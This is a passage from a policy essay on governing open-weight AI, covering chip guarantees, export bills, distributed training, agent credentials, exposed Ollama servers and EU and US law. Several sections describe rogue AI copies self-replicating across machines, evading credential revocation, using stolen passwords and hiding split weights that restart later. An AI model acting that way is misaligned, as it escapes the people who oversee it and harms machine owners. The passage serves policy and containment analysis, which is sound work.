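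*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip would have a "guarantee processor" beside it, inside a secure enclosure, to make verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. A company could prove to a foreign government that it had followed agreed safety rules in a training run, without revealing its model. In some versions, the processor would also enforce the rules by blocking jobs that break them. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could update the rules without replacing the chips.

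Countries would first have to trust the device, and they have reason to be careful. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the device together and justify each choice to one another, or that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. In the second design, both processors check everything, and the device locks if their results differ. That would prevent either bloc from secretly allowing a forbidden job, but it seems that either bloc could shut the device down by making its own processor return a different result.

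An attacker could also tamper with the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive testing of a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If an attacker slips in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for failures among 1,000 operators, but here the large number helps the inspector. But stealing a powerful model from inside the system might require only one compromised device, and the chance of sampling it is 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, including inspectors at the factories, randomly assigned deliveries and intelligence agencies looking for violations.

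The factory inspections and the device itself both cost money. Aarne and Petrie hope that security will add so little to the price of an AI chip that duplicating the components, and so going from, say, 5% of the price to 10%, would still be acceptable. They also discuss how to prevent abuse of power, for example by requiring several approvers to agree on new rules and keeping a baseline set of rules that also works as a bill of rights. These safeguards would limit what a single government could do with the system, but they would help less against a group of governments that agreed to restrict everyone else.

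### Chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location checking for advanced chips that American companies sell abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections of the buyer's site, statements by companies, and signals from the chip. Signals from the chip are the strictest of the three.

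The industry disagrees about whether the strict version would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

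The Chip Security Act might not require much. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a mechanism of its choice "to the maximum extent practicable." Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or hide evidence. The objection is sound, although the department could still make the visits unannounced.

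In July 2026, members of Congress moved to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. China's government denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The package also includes the Match Act and would restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*).

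The last committee chairman who had to approve the plan did so on December 3. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

### Chips and models outside the gate

The March text of the Chip Security Act applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips in the United States or those already abroad that stay where they are. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and no old chips wore out, chips sold before a new mechanism became compulsory would make up half of all capacity after one year and an eighth after three. This rapid decline would help a gate on the largest training runs, but the old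 chips could still run as many copies of a downloaded model as before.

Aarne and Petrie would register the large stocks of older chips and probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that some people would get small amounts of computing power outside the system, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. This is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from those models. It is less reassuring about self-replication, since Anthropic's tests suggest that fairly small models may soon be capable of it. As small models improve, some dangerous abilities that required the chips in the first row of the hardware table will run on those in lower rows, where the gate hardly works.

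Operators who need more computing power than a desktop provides can also look for a seller that doesn't check its customers. Hu and Rong describe Akash and io.net, "permissionless" markets where anyone can sell computing power and anyone can buy it. Software matches buyers with sellers, so there may be no company to check the customer, who might even be an AI agent paying for its own computing. Services such as Phala and Marlin add sealed hardware that hides the customer's work from the machine's owner, the only person a regulator could easily find. The same technology is used for attestation, which could prove to a regulator that a machine follows the rules.

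On these markets, buyers are harder to identify than suppliers of large machines. An operator who wants 16 H200s with fast connections between them needs a supplier with a data centre, and that supplier has electricity bills and purchase records that could identify it. A government could require such suppliers to check their customers or stay off these markets, but it could do little about thousands of people who each rent out one gaming computer.

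Whether many scattered machines can replace a data centre matters most for training. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging what they have learned. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of updates at two bytes each is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending one after every step would make training impractically slow, so distributed methods let each site work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary.

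Two projects have shown that models can be trained on widely distributed machines. According to Hu and Rong, INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a worldwide network of machines that anyone could join. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because each machine can generate attempts by itself. Participants in Covenant-72B, who did not need to trust one another, went further and carried out the initial training of a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet.

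The largest open-weight models have about 40 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, so controls on big data centres still affect anyone trying to train at the frontier. Distributed training is a more immediate problem for gates on modification, because fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Hu and Rong also point to what another researcher calls the "No-Off Problem", which is that no single participant can halt a model that many people are training together. A regulator could slow the run by finding the participants with the most chips and ordering them to leave, but the others could carry on.

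## Identifying, revoking and stopping running copies

Licences, hubs and export controls can't reach a model that runs on someone's desktop computer, but an agent built on that model still has to deal with other people's computers. It may need a bank to make a payment, a website to accept an order or a cloud company to rent it a machine. Whoever runs the service can ask who is responsible for the agent and turn it away if the answer isn't good enough, without first having to find the machine the agent runs on.

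### How an agent credential works

Suppose a small bookkeeping firm runs an open-weight model on its own server, and its agent pays suppliers through the firm's bank. The bank wants to know whether the agent belongs to the firm, which model it runs and what it may do. An agent credential is a signed digital statement of these facts.

An issuer first has to register the agent. The issuer could be the firm, the bank or an outside body that many banks trust. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the record should give the agent's unique identifier, owner, operator and issuer, and the tools and environments it may use. The record should also cover things that ordinary software lacks, such as the model, its memory stores, its right to create sub-agents and the actions that need a person's approval. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, describes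 credentials that tie an agent to its human or organisational owner, so that an investigator can trace the agent's actions back to a person.

The issuer also has to check what the firm tells it. In *AgentDID* (2026), a proposed scheme with no central authority, the firm registers an identifier and the agent gets a secret key for signing. The issuer tests whether the agent runs the claimed language model and has access to the declared tools, then signs credentials confirming both.

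When the agent requests a payment, it signs the request with its key. The bank checks the signature and looks the agent up in a registry. The registry design in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) approves an agent if

status = active, current time ≤ expiry time, and the issuer is on the authorised list

The record also contains hashes of the agent's capabilities and policies, but this lookup doesn't compare them with the request. The bank must check separately whether this agent may send $40,000 to a supplier it has never paid before.

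*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a bank checks a company before lending to it. The bank looks the company up in the state registry, finds out who manages it and contacts them to confirm that the person asking for the loan has authority to act for the company. No equivalent registry exists yet for AI agents.

A valid signature proves only that the sender has the key. The firm could switch to another model after registration, or the agent could copy its key to a second machine, and the bank would not notice. Chip attestation could partly solve this problem, but only for operators whose hardware supports it.

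### Expiry and revocation

*Authorization Architectures* lists reasons a credential may need to end, including finished tasks, changed prompts or models, leaked keys, corrupted memory and unusual patterns of activity. The issuer should also have to approve an agent again when someone gives it a new tool, even if its code hasn't changed. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that revoking a credential doesn't delete the record that investigators would need.

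After revoking a credential, the issuer has to tell everyone who might accept it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this is unreliable without a central provider that stays in contact with all of them. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents because they have to keep renewing them.

If the issuer can't announce a revocation, a credential that lasts L hours stays usable for an average of L/2 hours after the issuer decides to stop renewing it. A rogue agent with a 24-hour credential would have 12 more hours on average, and the copies in the Palisade test reached three new machines in under three hours. A one-hour credential would cut the average to 30 minutes, but a firm with 1,000 agents would then need 24,000 renewals a day, and an hour's outage at the issuer would stop all its agents,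 as with short-lived chip licences.

Even a revocation notice that arrives promptly may not stop work already in progress. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) takes its title from this problem. Revocation is also harder when a model has many copies. If 20 copies share one key, the issuer can stop them all at once but can't stop only the one that misbehaves. Giving each copy its own key lets the issuer stop just one, but the issuer then needs an up-to-date list of the copies to stop them all.

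### Refusing service to an agent

Hu and Rong distinguish two ways rules fail on decentralised systems. Sometimes nobody can identify a responsible person, and sometimes the person responsible can't change or stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service whose software kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

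Refusal can work in both cases because the bank controls its own accounts, whoever the operator is and whether or not the operator cooperates. It works best when the agent needs one particular service. If the bookkeeping firm's bank rejects the agent, the agent can't pay from that account. Refusal works less well for computing power because an agent rejected by one supplier can try another. Suppose 100 companies rent out suitable machines, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing an agent without a credential. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

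An agent without a credential can also act without asking for access. It can read public websites, write code and attack badly protected machines. It can use stolen passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or pose as a human customer. Some agents may not need a bank. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, where agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and produce offspring once their tokens are worth enough.

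The biggest weakness of identifying agents is probably that they can pose as humans. If websites treat agents worse than people, operators have a reason to disguise their agents, and websites then have a reason to demand identification from everyone. Much of the burden of a rule meant for machines would then fall on people who want to stay anonymous. For example, a journalist whose agent gathers documents about a government might not want the agent to carry a credential that can be traced to them.

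Credentials could also exclude legitimate operators. A bank might accept only credentials from a few large issuers, which might approve only well-known models. A student running a harmless model they had modified themselves would then be locked out. An issuer that many services rely on could put a firm out of business by revoking its agents' credentials, whether by mistake or under political pressure.

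Hu and Rong would require anyone who governs through technical rules to meet four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. For a credential issuer, this might mean a public mandate, a right of appeal, published reasons and competition from other issuers. But revocation is most useful when it takes effect before an appeal can be heard. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend the credential first and decide later whether to revoke it permanently.

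### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

Standards bodies have started with the easier case, where the operator cooperates. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. In its March 2026 response to a US government consultation, the foundation described a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what organisations have put in place (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

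The consultation came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to adapt existing standards. One candidate is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user through limited tokens instead of the user's password. Another is SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. A third, SCIM, could create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems.

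The questions in the NIST paper show how early this work is. They include what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should last for one task or longer, and how to revoke its keys. The project will focus on agents inside companies, and its first phase leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", the agents a bank would most want to identify when it can't rely on the operator.

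Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration. In August, NIST warned in a blog post that many of the security problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the project, still lists *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as soliciting comments.

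PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that government agencies also have no unified system for establishing the identity of their own AI agents, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

Engineers have submitted drafts on agent certificates, delegation and token revocation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the web standards body W3C than one might expect, and names six other organisations working on AI standards.

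AI agents have no certificate issuer that strangers trust, and more technical standards won't create one by themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares the situation with Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free, automated certificates for secure connections and became almost universal. No single organisation has both the standing and the money to create an equivalent for agents. The paper suggests a government-funded standards body, but none has taken on the job. Let's Encrypt also had an easier task in one respect, because it mainly has to check who controls a web address, while an issuer for agents may have to test a model and its tools.

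### How independent operators run their models

All of these schemes assume that the operator controls the agent it registers, but many operators leave their servers open to strangers. Ollama, the model hub mentioned earlier, also supplies software for running models locally. By default the software accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counts 12,269 servers open this way in February and reports that Ollama's maintainers don't plan to add a password check. Visitors could run the models and, on some servers, take the owner's privately fine-tuned weights.

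Other counts are much higher. Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* reports that more than 48% of the servers advertised the ability to use tools, for example to run code. Another research group counted 152,137 servers over 362 days. A count over many months includes servers that were open only briefly, so it will exceed the number open on any one day. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 15 kinds of software, not only Ollama, and found 320,102 public-facing services, though a public-facing service may still require a password. A later version of that study, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), reports that unauthenticated access to critical operations was widespread.

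These scans show that careless operators are numerous and easy to find. They don't show what share of all operators is careless, because none of them can find operators who keep their servers private.

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, studied what strangers do with open servers by building honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The honeypots imitated Ollama's responses, including realistic delays, but had no model behind them. A simple version always gave the same answers, while a more elaborate one remembered each visitor and could solve basic sums. The researchers ran one of each on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network from June 29 to September 20, 2026.

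In 84 days the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 per decoy per day. A few addresses sent tens of thousands of requests each, but the typical address sent far fewer. About 79% of interactions were only queries about which models or software the server had. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", and were probably sent to check that a real model was answering.

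The decoys received 3,983 requests to download, create, upload or delete models. Of the 3,832 download requests, 501 were for models with their refusals removed. In 29 requests, visitors tried to create a new model under the name of a well-known one. Other visitors tried to read cloud passwords and login keys, install software that mines cryptocurrency, or get the model to read and write files.

Elzer and colleagues measured attempts on decoy servers. They saw only 19 plainly toxic prompts, such as requests for drug recipes, and saw nobody use a decoy to attack someone else. Many of the visitors may have been researchers or scanning companies. The study shows that some strangers are looking for servers to exploit, but not how many real servers they have taken over.

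A gate that trusts the operator can fail even if the operator is honest. Suppose the bookkeeping firm registers its agent truthfully, then accidentally exposes its Ollama server. An attacker replaces the model with a different one under the same name. The firm's harness keeps calling the model by that name, and the bank keeps receiving validly signed requests. If the signing key is on the same server, the attacker may also be able to steal it.

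The firm could keep its key on a separate machine and have the harness check the model file's hash before using it. An issuer could also scan an applicant's servers before granting a credential and at each renewal, since outsiders already scan servers across the whole internet.

Hijacked servers could also supply computing power to copies that nobody would rent a machine to. An agent's harness might run on a cheap computer and send its prompts to someone else's open server, much as the University of Toronto worm used captured machines for its reasoning. The server's owner would notice at most a higher electricity bill.

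### Stopping an unauthorised copy

Palisade's chain of copies ran through Canada, the United States, Finland and India. If a similar chain appeared outside a laboratory and the owner of the Finnish machine noticed it, a different person or organisation would have to take each step towards stopping it.

| Step | Who can act today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The machine's owner, its host or a victim | Nobody monitors every machine that could run a copy |
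| Attribution | Owners and hosts from their logs, and police | The weights identify the model but not the operator |
| Notice to the host | Anyone who finds the copy | Hosts may be abroad, slow to answer or hard to identify |
| Removal | The owner or host, or an outsider with consent or legal authority | The model's developer has no control over the machine |
| Check for further copies | Each owner, for its own machines | Nobody can search all the others |

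The Finnish owner's logs might show that the attack came from the American machine, and that machine's logs might show that it was attacked from Canada. Investigators would also have to trace the chain forwards to India. They need every owner to keep logs and share them, and the chain can grow while they wait for a reply. An owner who deletes the copy without fixing the flaw and changing the passwords may soon find another copy on the machine.

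The last step is the hardest, because small failure rates add up across copies as they do across operators. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of finding them all. If one copy escapes, and it and its successors each make a new copy every hour, there will be 16 after four hours. Real targets would be much harder to break into than Palisade's, so growth would probably be slower, but an incomplete search would still only postpone the problem.

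*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops copies from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat permanently. A rogue system might split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when it finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions. Nobody has observed anything like this, and delays between devices might make such a system very slow. Still, the possibility makes a lack of activity poor evidence that every copy is gone.

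A developer that keeps its weights private can at least search its own records. After the July disclosures, Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* wants a check for stolen weights after every such incident and asks who should carry it out. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so investigators have to look for running copies instead.

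*Elias Schmied's Shortform* proposes negotiating with escaped copies, which may only want computing power to do well on their tasks, and offering not to delete them if they return to the laboratory. One reply objects that this would reward AI systems for gaining leverage through threats. Another expects the copies to be open-weight agents that criminals have sent out, which would be poor negotiating partners. The second objection seems stronger where many independent operators run the models, because a copy that anyone can download has no laboratory to return to.

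### Who would lead a response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers measures at a single facility, such as isolating a system or pressing its kill switch. Class 1 adds restrictions on data centres and networks, and Class 2 includes shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system actively resists, the recommendation is to take deliberate steps, each with approval from a higher authority.

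Class 1 measures assume that the copies depend on infrastructure the authorities can control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a group of modest agents spread over consumer devices might not depend on it. Class 2 measures could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Neither class would suit a few hundred copies on household computers, which could be too scattered for Class 1 measures and not nearly dangerous enough to justify Class 2.

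In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also urge governments to prepare. They recommend better protection for model weights, but this comes too late for a model whose weights are already public. RAND, which published that work, describes in a separate report its exercises in which participants play senior US officials facing an AI crisis.

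These measures have only been proposed or rehearsed. The Future Society, a policy group, notes that California, New York and the European Union require reports of AI incidents, but that the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. A reporting requirement also does little when an operator doesn't know that its server is running someone else's agent. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

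Chatham House suggests building on existing institutions to handle AI incidents that cross borders, instead of waiting for a treaty. A United Nations technology office could write the protocols. For a chain of infected machines like Palisade's, a useful protocol would name an office in each country that answers calls at night and can reach a machine's owner within an hour.

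## Legal duties, and operators the law cannot reach

An official who finds the owner of an infected machine still needs a law that obliges someone to act. Legislators have placed most duties on the companies that develop models, fewer on those that modify them, and fewer still on operators that only run them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets out where one company's duties end and the next one's begin.

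### Who counts as a provider

The Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. A company based outside Europe can be a provider, and offering weights for download counts as placing a model on the market. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is low, since training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations.

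| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with "systemic risk", open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
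| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemptions apply only if anyone may use, change and share the model without paying, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the exemption by charging commercial users or by collecting downloaders' personal data for anything but security. Some Chinese developers may lose it because their new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports.

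The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The Commission may need that power for models like V3, DeepSeek's best model of 2024, which was very probably below the threshold. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. That would come to almost exactly 10^25 operations if every chip had run without pause at the H100's peak 16-bit speed, and training runs usually reach less than half of peak speed.

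### One model and three companies

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights under a free licence. A ten-person company in Lyon fine-tunes the model to handle travel bookings. A travel agency in Porto runs the fine-tuned model on a rented server and uses it to answer customers.

The Chinese developer is the provider, and because the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, its free licence doesn't exempt it from any of the duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Commission's guidelines, these duties continue for as long as the model is in use. Some of them make little sense for an open release, because anyone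 can download the weights for free and the developer can't fix a fault in copies it doesn't control.

The Lyon company becomes a provider only if it changes the model enough. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, the question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which were still the current version in May 2026, supply a rule of thumb. The modifier becomes a provider if

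computing power used for the modification > 1/3 × computing power used to train the original

In this case the threshold is 10^25 operations, which would take about 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. If the Lyon company uses 1,000 chip-hours, it is far below the threshold. If it did cross the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission, but its documentation would only need to cover its own changes and new training data.

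Lyon may not know how much computing power the Chinese developer used. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a modifier that can't find or estimate the figure should use a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

The Porto agency has no legal duties for the model itself. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original developer keeps those duties, while companies that build AI systems from the model take on the duties for those systems. For a booking assistant, the main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing new transparency rules on August 2, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). An agency that used the model to screen job applicants would face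 heavier duties. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 revision of the AI Act, delays some requirements and simplifies others for small organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

The Chinese developer could end its duties for the model by adding a sentence to its licence that explicitly excludes the EU market. Those duties would then pass to whichever company brings the model into Europe inside a product. That could be the ten-person company in Lyon, which has no way to document how somebody else trained the model.

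### What the compute test misses

A modifier can make a model much more dangerous with very little computing power. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the House committee's findings on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400. At a dollar per chip-hour, $4,400 buys about 6 × 10^21 operations. For any model over the 10^25-operation line, a modifier becomes a provider only by using more than 3.3 × 10^24 operations, over 500 times as many.

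The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most people who fine-tune models wouldn't face a provider's paperwork. That makes sense for the vast majority of derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, according to longform.social. But a second test could be added, based on whether the modifier removed safeguards, regardless of how much compute that took. The broader wording about a significant change in systemic risk might already allow such a test. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even with a second test, someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads it under a pseudonym is unlikely to send the Commission any documents.

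### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

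Investigations may take years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports on a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, with an overall limit of ten years. By then, a model's weights would have passed through many generations of derivatives.

Enforcing a fine also depends on the developer having assets to seize. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue, staff or bank account, and it could fail to appoint a representative. The Commission would find it easier to deal with the model hubs and cloud companies that distribute the model in Europe, but the Porto agency would still have its copy after those companies took the model down.

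### American duties and the House report

American companies are free to use Chinese models, although some government departments ban them, according to a July report relayed by Slashdot, a technology news site. In August, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, was still waiting for a committee to amend and vote on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill.

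State laws on frontier AI also target developers. California's 2025 law covers those that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so a firm that only runs someone else's model has no duties under it. Most American operators are mainly subject to ordinary law, under which someone who tells an agent to break into a server commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. This deters people who expect to get caught, but it applies only after the harm is done.

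In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China proposed controls that would reach some operators sooner. The committees had spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs.

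Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that spending figures can reveal little about how widely American companies use Chinese models. Download figures are more informative, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading hub in the preceding year. The committees also note that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. This had already happened with Cursor, and an outside developer had to identify the Moonshot model it was using.

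The committees compare the situation with that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. Congress heard warnings about them in 2012 and later had to pay $5 billion to remove their equipment from American networks. The comparison is weaker for AI models that are easy to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

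Among the 12 recommendations that Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny describe are:

- an American initiative to build competitive open-weight models
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process
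- a ban on them in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The ban on contract work would be a full control gate, with a stated condition and an official who can grant a waiver. It would probably work well on companies that want federal money and have lawyers to read the rules. The ban would need a definition of "Chinese-developed", since an American company may have retrained a Qwen model so heavily that it has little in common with the original. The bill of materials would help only if there were records of which model each one was built from, and most models on Hugging Face list no parent.

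The proposed gate also depends on a model's origin rather than its capabilities. An American open-weight model equally good at hacking would pass, and the committees want somebody to build a model that can compete. Such a model would ease their worries about dependence on China but do nothing about unauthorised copies.

Other proposals concern the model's behaviour. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and to set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. A quick public assessment could help the many operators who would avoid a model if they knew it was dangerous. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give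 US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Weights published in another country

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea could prosecute the attacker, if it could find them, and make its banks improve their security, but it had no say over the decision to publish the model's weights.

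A government in that position can try to keep a model out by ordering local hubs and cloud companies to remove it. Honest companies would mostly comply, but others could download the file through a foreign server in an afternoon. Trade restrictions on the developer don't prevent such downloads. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what Americans may export to Zhipu, for example, but Americans can still download its models. The new US rule on rented chips could delay the next release, but it doesn't affect models that are already out.

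Strict local rules can also backfire. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, warns that each added compliance requirement may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, including services hosted in China that do no screening. It recommends the more modest goal of making abuse difficult enough to deter casual attackers, with a basic legal framework for accountability when a sophisticated attack succeeds.

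Only the developer's own government can reliably prevent a release. According to the House committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Its reasons would presumably be commercial or strategic, but the restriction would affect later operators much as a safety gate would. Other countries can therefore gain more from an agreement with China than from almost anything they do at home.

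On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China and the United States. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

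The compact has no agreed text yet, and two of the guardrails are hard to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot step in when someone else's copy goes wrong or keep the model from bad actors. If negotiators want those two guardrails to cover open-weight models, they will have to decide which models nobody should publish. Without that decision, the compact will mainly cover developers that still control their models.

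Britain's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closer to regulating operators, because it would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cybersecurity rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A data centre that finds somebody else's agent on its machines might then have to tell the authorities, whichever country the weights came from.

### When there is nobody to address

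All these laws work by telling somebody what to do. In their paper on decentralised AI, Hu and Rong call this "normative address". They say it assumes that the authorities can identify someone responsible, have jurisdiction over that person and can check whether the person complies, and that the person can change what the system does.

Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers, any of which may be under one company's control or spread among many people. The table shows both extremes for each layer.

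| Layer | Centralised | Decentralised | What an authority loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A private model | Modified copies on many sites | Someone who can recall the model |
| Training | One company's machines | Strangers' machines working together | Someone who can halt the run |
| Computing power | A known cloud company | Sealed machines rented on an open market | A view of what the machine is doing |
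| Harness | A platform such as ChatGPT | An agent that changes its own settings | A stable system to certify |
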